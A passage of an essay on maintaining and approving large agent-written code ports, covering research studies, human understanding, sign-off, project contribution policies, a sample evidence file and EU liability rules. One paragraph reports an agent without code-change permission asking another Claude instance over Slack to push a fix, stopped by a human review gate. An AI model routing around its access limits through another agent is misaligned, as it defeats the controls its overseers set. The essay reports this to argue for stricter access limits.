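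Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents make three successive changes to small Python projects. On the later changes, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers' code. But two thirds of the agent-modified codebases already failed hidden tests of an earlier change. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did slightly better than on the developers' code, by 2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1).

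The two results seem to conflict, since the functions in Patel and colleagues' experiment had also passed their tests. Most likely, those tests didn't cover the changed input checks. If so, both experiments suggest that hidden defects hinder later agents much more than awkward code does. That is encouraging for ports, because a thorough comparison with the old program would then help later agents as well as users. But the second experiment's projects had a median of only 1,744 lines of Python, and neither experiment had people do the later work.

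It is unclear whether agents can acquire a theory in Naur's sense. An agent that starts a new session is in much the same position as the second compiler group, because it has the text but not the people who wrote it. But it can read far faster than the group could, so Naur's claim that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone may be too strong for agents. His example suggests testing whether an agent has acquired a theory by checking whether it uses what the program already has.

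*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) finds that agents often fail to reuse existing code. As their own code accumulates, they rely more on functions' names and parameters and less on rereading the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* finds that, in 465 agent-written pull requests, lower code quality was associated with agents using more tokens on review.

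Agents can also fail when a team most needs them. Suppose the shop's checkout stops working on a Friday evening, and either the agents' repairs don't help or the supplier's service is down. Somebody then has to find the fault in code that no employee has read. A contract with a second supplier helps during an outage, but not when neither supplier's model can find the fault. None of the studies above measured how long people need to do this, but a team can measure it by having people repair a planted fault without agents a few times a year.

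### Rebuilding the understanding

Design notes are the cheapest place to start. Osmani recommends writing down only what the code can't express, such as business rules, trade-offs and the history behind an odd-looking solution. For Bun's pipes, two lines would do:

```rust
// libuv still needs this memory after close() returns.
// on_pipe_close frees it later, so Rust must not.
Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
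```

Without the comment, a person or an agent tidying up could mistake the deliberate "leak" for a bug and remove it.

For less familiar code, Osmani wants an agent to write a short memo before it changes anything. The memo lists where the code starts, what calls it, who owns it, which tests cover it and which questions remain open, with a source that a reader can check for each claim. The next agent can start from the memo instead of repeating the research. After a migration, the team should also keep the translation guide and the table of ownership decisions, since they are the closest thing to a record of the agents' reasons.

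Notes alone don't pass on a theory, as the compiler story shows. Naur thought newcomers had to work closely with people who already had it, much as people learn a musical instrument. For a port, somebody who knew the old code can go through one module at a time with a colleague, comparing both versions side by side. Afterwards the colleague should be able to explain why the module works as it does and where a proposed change would go.

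Guided reading takes time but is practical if the team is selective. At 400 lines an hour, ten engineers who each read for four hours a week would need almost a year to read Bun's 780,000 lines, and much of the code would change in the meantime. They could read the most important fifth in about ten weeks.

Fixing a bug by hand tests an engineer's understanding of a module better than reading the code does, because an engineer who has misunderstood the module will usually get the fix wrong. A team could reserve one ordinary bug a week for this and let agents fix the rest. The engineer may ask an agent questions but should find the cause and write the fix themselves. This is slower than using an agent, so unless the team treats it as training, the engineer will hand the bug over as soon as a deadline approaches.

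Clean-up needs a budget of its own. He and colleagues suggest periods of restructuring that start when measures of code quality get worse. To choose modules, a team can estimate how soon the work pays for itself. If cleaning up a module takes c hours and then saves s hours on each of f changes a month, it pays off after

c / (s · f) months

If a clean-up takes 40 hours and saves two hours per change, the team recovers that time after 20 changes. That takes five months if the module changes four times a month. If it changes twice a year, it takes ten years, and the team should probably leave the module alone. The old program's history gives a first estimate of how often a module will change, because parts that changed often before the port will probably change often after it.

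People should read a module before agents restructure it. The main advantage of a line-by-line port is that the team that knew the old code can still find its way around, and each clean-up makes the code less familiar. If agents tidy the whole port before anyone has read it, the team may understand the code less well, even if it is more elegant.

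## Who is responsible for the result and what they sign

When Sumner merged Bun's port, he approved a million lines of code after reading only some of them. Approving an ordinary pull request means roughly "I have read this and see no reason to stop it". Nobody could honestly say that about the port, so a team that merges code it hasn't fully read has to decide what its approval means.

One click on "approve" tends to blur three things: *authority to merge*, which is permission to put a change into the main code; the *duty to repair* the code when it fails; and *liability*, which determines who pays for the harm. In the online shop, a senior developer might merge the Rust checkout, but if it failed at night, the payments team would have to fix it and the company would refund the customers. A developer who merges changes but never has to repair them has less reason to be careful.

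The authority to merge is the only one of the three that a company can hand to an agent. With Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, in beta since November 2026, a team writes its approval policy in a file, and Claude approves routine changes where the policy allows it. Riskier changes wait for approval from people the team has named. The team also chooses whether a change's author counts as one of its approvers. The team can start in an observe mode, in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The customer's staff still have to fix any problems it misses.

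An agent's authority depends on what it can reach, regardless of its instructions. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an agent that investigated incidents at Anthropic and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance over Slack to push a fix, but a human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that limits on an agent's access must include its access to other agents.

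### Why a signature alone adds no safety

Suppose that one port in ten has a serious fault, and that an approver signs 98% of the ports that reach their desk, good or bad. The share of faulty ports among those signed is

P(faulty | signed) = P(faulty) · P(signed | faulty) / P(signed)

Both probabilities of signing are 0.98, so they cancel, and one signed port in ten is still faulty. Now suppose the approver refuses to sign unless a comparison on held-out inputs is clean, and that this stops 80% of the faulty ports and 5% of the good ones:

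0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

The risk falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the comparison did all of that. CI could apply the same rule without anybody's signature.

A signature can still help indirectly, because people who expect to answer for a release have a reason to demand better evidence. They also need the power to say no and the time to examine that evidence, and time is already short. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Anyone in that position who has to sign all of it will sign most of it unread.

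Requiring a senior engineer's sign-off may do little to address the cause of a failure, as a disputed case at Amazon suggests. In March 2026, after a series of outages, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report about an internal briefing. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless treats the extra reviews as fact. It also reports Amazon's explanation that the one AI-related incident happened because an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal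 wiki. If that is right, sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineer knew the wiki was outdated.

Even an automatic gate can check for a signature without checking what somebody signed. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* includes a sample script that blocks a release to production unless there is an authorisation. Its central test amounts to this:

```bash
if [ -z "$RELEASE_APPROVAL" ]; then exit 2; fi
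```

The script is only a teaching example. It stops the release if the variable is empty but accepts any text, including last month's approval. A real gate should confirm who gave the approval and tie it to one exact build, so that the approval lapses when the code changes. For example, an approval of Bun's port in June would have been for a rather different program from the one that shipped in August.

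### Must somebody understand the code?

The Linux kernel's developers hold the strictest version of the view that someone must understand code before it is merged. Their *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit", or not to submit it. The more of a change a tool has generated, the more scrutiny contributors should expect. They should also disclose their prompts, or the script if a fixed program made the edits, so that reviewers can judge the instructions as well as the resulting code.

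Every Linux kernel patch carries a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code, not that the code works. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding this line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The edition for Linux 7.0 also calls for an `Assisted-by` line that names the agent and model. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting, where Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus and promised a document but not enforcement.

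LLVM, the compiler project that Rust's compiler relies on, is more explicit about reading. Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before they ask anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. The project bans agents that act without human approval, with one exception so far, for a bot that maintains build files. LLVM gives a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations, as an example of a valuable contribution, but contributors must still read the code themselves.

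Zig, the language that Bun left, avoids the question of responsibility by banning language models. Its code of conduct prohibits using them for issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker, even to translate a comment. The ban also covers careful contributors who understand every generated line.

None of these projects could have accepted Bun's port as Sumner made it. Bun's team may still have been right to accept it, because the projects' rules mostly protect volunteers from strangers' contributions, and Bun's team chose to take on the port itself. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025 as the reason for its rule, and LLVM's "golden rule" is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. The requirement that somebody can answer questions about the code is harder to dismiss,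 because a company needs that as much as a volunteer project does.

Microsoft states that its .NET team "has full ownership for everything we ship", regardless of who or what wrote it. But the Copilot agent worked there only when a maintainer asked it to, and on changes that people could read. On one Saturday, the engineer who describes the experiment assigned the agent more than 20 issues from a phone and had reviewed 22 pull requests by the evening. One thread-safety fix took about ten minutes. A team could make the same statement about a million lines of rewritten code, but that wouldn't identify anyone who could explain the code.

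The opposing view is that a person may be responsible for the evidence and the process instead of for every line. Anthropic works this way on its own code, of which Claude writes about 80%, according to Clinton. The company sorts its code by risk and keeps human review for the regulated or critical parts. It logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people check a sample weighted towards risky code. A new reviewing agent only posts comments for people to approve until it has earned trust, and the security team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves most of them to be caught in other ways.

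People already answer for work they haven't inspected line by line. A finance director signs the accounts without checking each invoice. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of its failed migration, £81,620. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure the bank got enough assurance from its supplier that the supplier was ready. Abarca was personally responsible for the quality of that evidence, but wasn't expected to have read the platform's code.

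The analogy with the finance director is weaker than it looks, though. Someone in the company looked at each invoice, and the director can ask that person about it, but a port by agents may contain code that no person has ever read. That matters less for judging whether the port behaves like the old program than the kernel's rule implies, because a good comparison of the two programs can be stronger evidence than a tired reader's opinion. But it is a serious problem for whoever has to repair the code, since a comparison that found no differences doesn't help them find a fault. A workable rule would let people approve a release on the evidence, but require that, before the team deletes the old version, every module has an owner who understands it well enough to repair it.

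### Agreeing on the conditions beforehand

The value of evidence depends on the standard a team holds it to. The team should write down that standard, like the rules for stopping a release, before anybody sees the results. Medical researchers similarly register what a trial will measure before they treat the first patient.

In *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, Anthropic advises companies to define a target, a certificate and the release's promotion policy before the agents start. The target describes the finished system, and the certificate is the evidence required to show that the port has reached it. Anthropic argues that agents can finish such a project in months, but that change management still sets the pace. Its guide to large migrations adds that without a strong judge that can assess the old and new code on equal terms, the project has no exit condition,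 meaning that nobody could tell when it was finished.

Anthropic sells the agents, and customers will buy more of the agents' work if a certificate can replace human reading. The advice to settle the conditions first is still good, and following it takes the customer time before any agent runs. But the customer can't rely on a vendor to decide how strict the conditions should be. If the team discovers halfway through that a condition was badly chosen, it should be free to change it, provided it records who made the change, when and why.

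### An evidence file for a payments service

Suppose the shop has ported its payments service, and the new version has 48,000 lines of code. The head of engineering must decide whether to release it to the first 1% of customers. The figures and names in this evidence file are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | build 7c41e0, to replace release 8.14 |
| Scope | all five modules of the payments service; the separate fraud checks stay in TypeScript |
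| Audit | the port builds on a machine without the old compiler; CI runs 3,212 of the 3,220 old tests, with a written reason for each of the other eight |
| Comparison | 50,000 held-out orders, no unexplained differences |
| Planted bugs | the comparison caught 184 of 200 |
| Known differences | new wording in two error messages (Pavel Novak accepted this); orders for zero euros no longer go to the card company (Amara Osei accepted this) |
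| Rollback | one flag; the team practised it in four minutes; the old version can read all new records |
| Rules for stopping | more than 20 failures in the first 10,000 requests, or a single double charge |

A second table breaks the evidence down by module:

| Module | Risk | Lines | Lines a person has read | Planted bugs caught | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card charges | high | 6,000 | all | 58 of 60 | Amara Osei |
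| Refunds and gift cards | high | 5,000 | all | 49 of 50 | Jonas Lind |
| Month-end accounts | high | 7,000 | none | 9 of 20 | Mei Tan |
| Bank file formats | medium | 12,000 | 3,000, at random | 40 of 40 | Jonas Lind |
| Staff screens | low | 18,000 | 2,000, at random | 28 of 30 | Pavel Novak |

The overall score for planted bugs is 92%, but the score for the month-end accounts is only 45%, probably because replaying orders seldom runs code that is used once a month. Nobody has read that module either, so the head of engineering should leave the month-end accounts on the old version for now. Reading the module's 7,000 lines would take about 18 hours at 400 lines an hour, and the team could replay a year of past month-ends in the meantime.

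The comparison found no differences in 50,000 orders. By the rule of three, this puts the share of wrong orders below about 0.006%, with 95% confidence. The shop takes 20,000 orders a day, so there could still be about one wrong order a day once everybody has moved, even if future orders resemble the tested ones. A shop can probably accept that if the error is in a delivery charge, but it might not if the wrong card is charged.

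After working through the file, the head of engineering could honestly sign something like this:

> I have checked the evidence for build 7c41e0. This approval covers four modules with 41,000 lines of code, 25,000 of which nobody has read. I accept the two known differences and authorise a release to 1% of customers for two weeks. The month-end accounts stay on the old version.

This statement is much narrower than "approved", and anybody can later check whether it was true. The figures should come straight from CI, because an agent that wrote both the port and the file could make the same mistake in both. The head of engineering can test the file in a few minutes by choosing a bug, having somebody plant it, and checking whether the comparison fails.

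Naming owners is useless if they don't know they've been named. Each owner has to agree to the role, have permission to change the module and have repaired at least one fault in it. Each also needs a deputy, since people go on holiday and change jobs. Mei Tan may reasonably refuse to own the month-end accounts until somebody has read them, which is another way the file can lead to a "no".

### What the law asks of the company

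The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, whether installed or used as an online service. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must pass by that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The basic claim therefore doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line, or on how conscientiously the company supervised the agent.

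The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or damage to property or data used only for work. If a faulty port wipes a customer's family photos, the customer may have a claim under the directive. A customer overcharged 4.90 euros for delivery has to rely on contract and consumer law.

Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A company that can't reconstruct how it checked a port is therefore at a disadvantage. An evidence file helps, but a claimant's lawyer can also use an entry that marks a high-risk module as unread, which is a reason to read the module rather than omit the entry. In most member states, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific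 and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence is unlikely to work for a fault that running both versions on an empty file would have revealed.

The directive exempts open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the result. The agent's supplier is less likely to be held liable, because an agent that wrote the code but doesn't ship with it is probably a tool and not a component. Whether the company can recover its losses from the supplier depends mostly on their contract.

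The Cyber Resilience Act makes the duty to repair a legal one for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had 24 hours to give an early warning once it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. They include a security risk assessment, technical documentation and security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act makes no exception for code that an agent wrote, so a manufacturer needs people or agents who can still repair the port in its fifth year. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the new duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A port could count as such a modification if it affects the product's security or purpose, even if it is otherwise faithful. The Act largely doesn't cover the shop's own servers,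 because the shop doesn't sell that software.

Financial firms also have to separate the people who make a change from those who approve it. Rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, require the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires someone other than the author to do any manual code review before release, and management to approve the result. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes managers of listed companies responsible for controls over financial reporting, and auditors usually check that no one can both write and release a change to an accounting system.

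These rules were written for people. If Amara Osei instructs an agent and then approves what it produces, the safe reading is that she has approved her own change, so a bank using Claude Ship should not count approval from the person who instructed the agent. It is less clear how an auditor should treat one Claude instance approving another's code. Anthropic describes duties as separate if the agent that wrote the code can't approve it, and its playbook still requires a person's approval before the merge. Two instances of the same model share its blind spots, so a bank that let the second instance replace that person would have separate accounts in its log but little independence between the writer and the reviewer.
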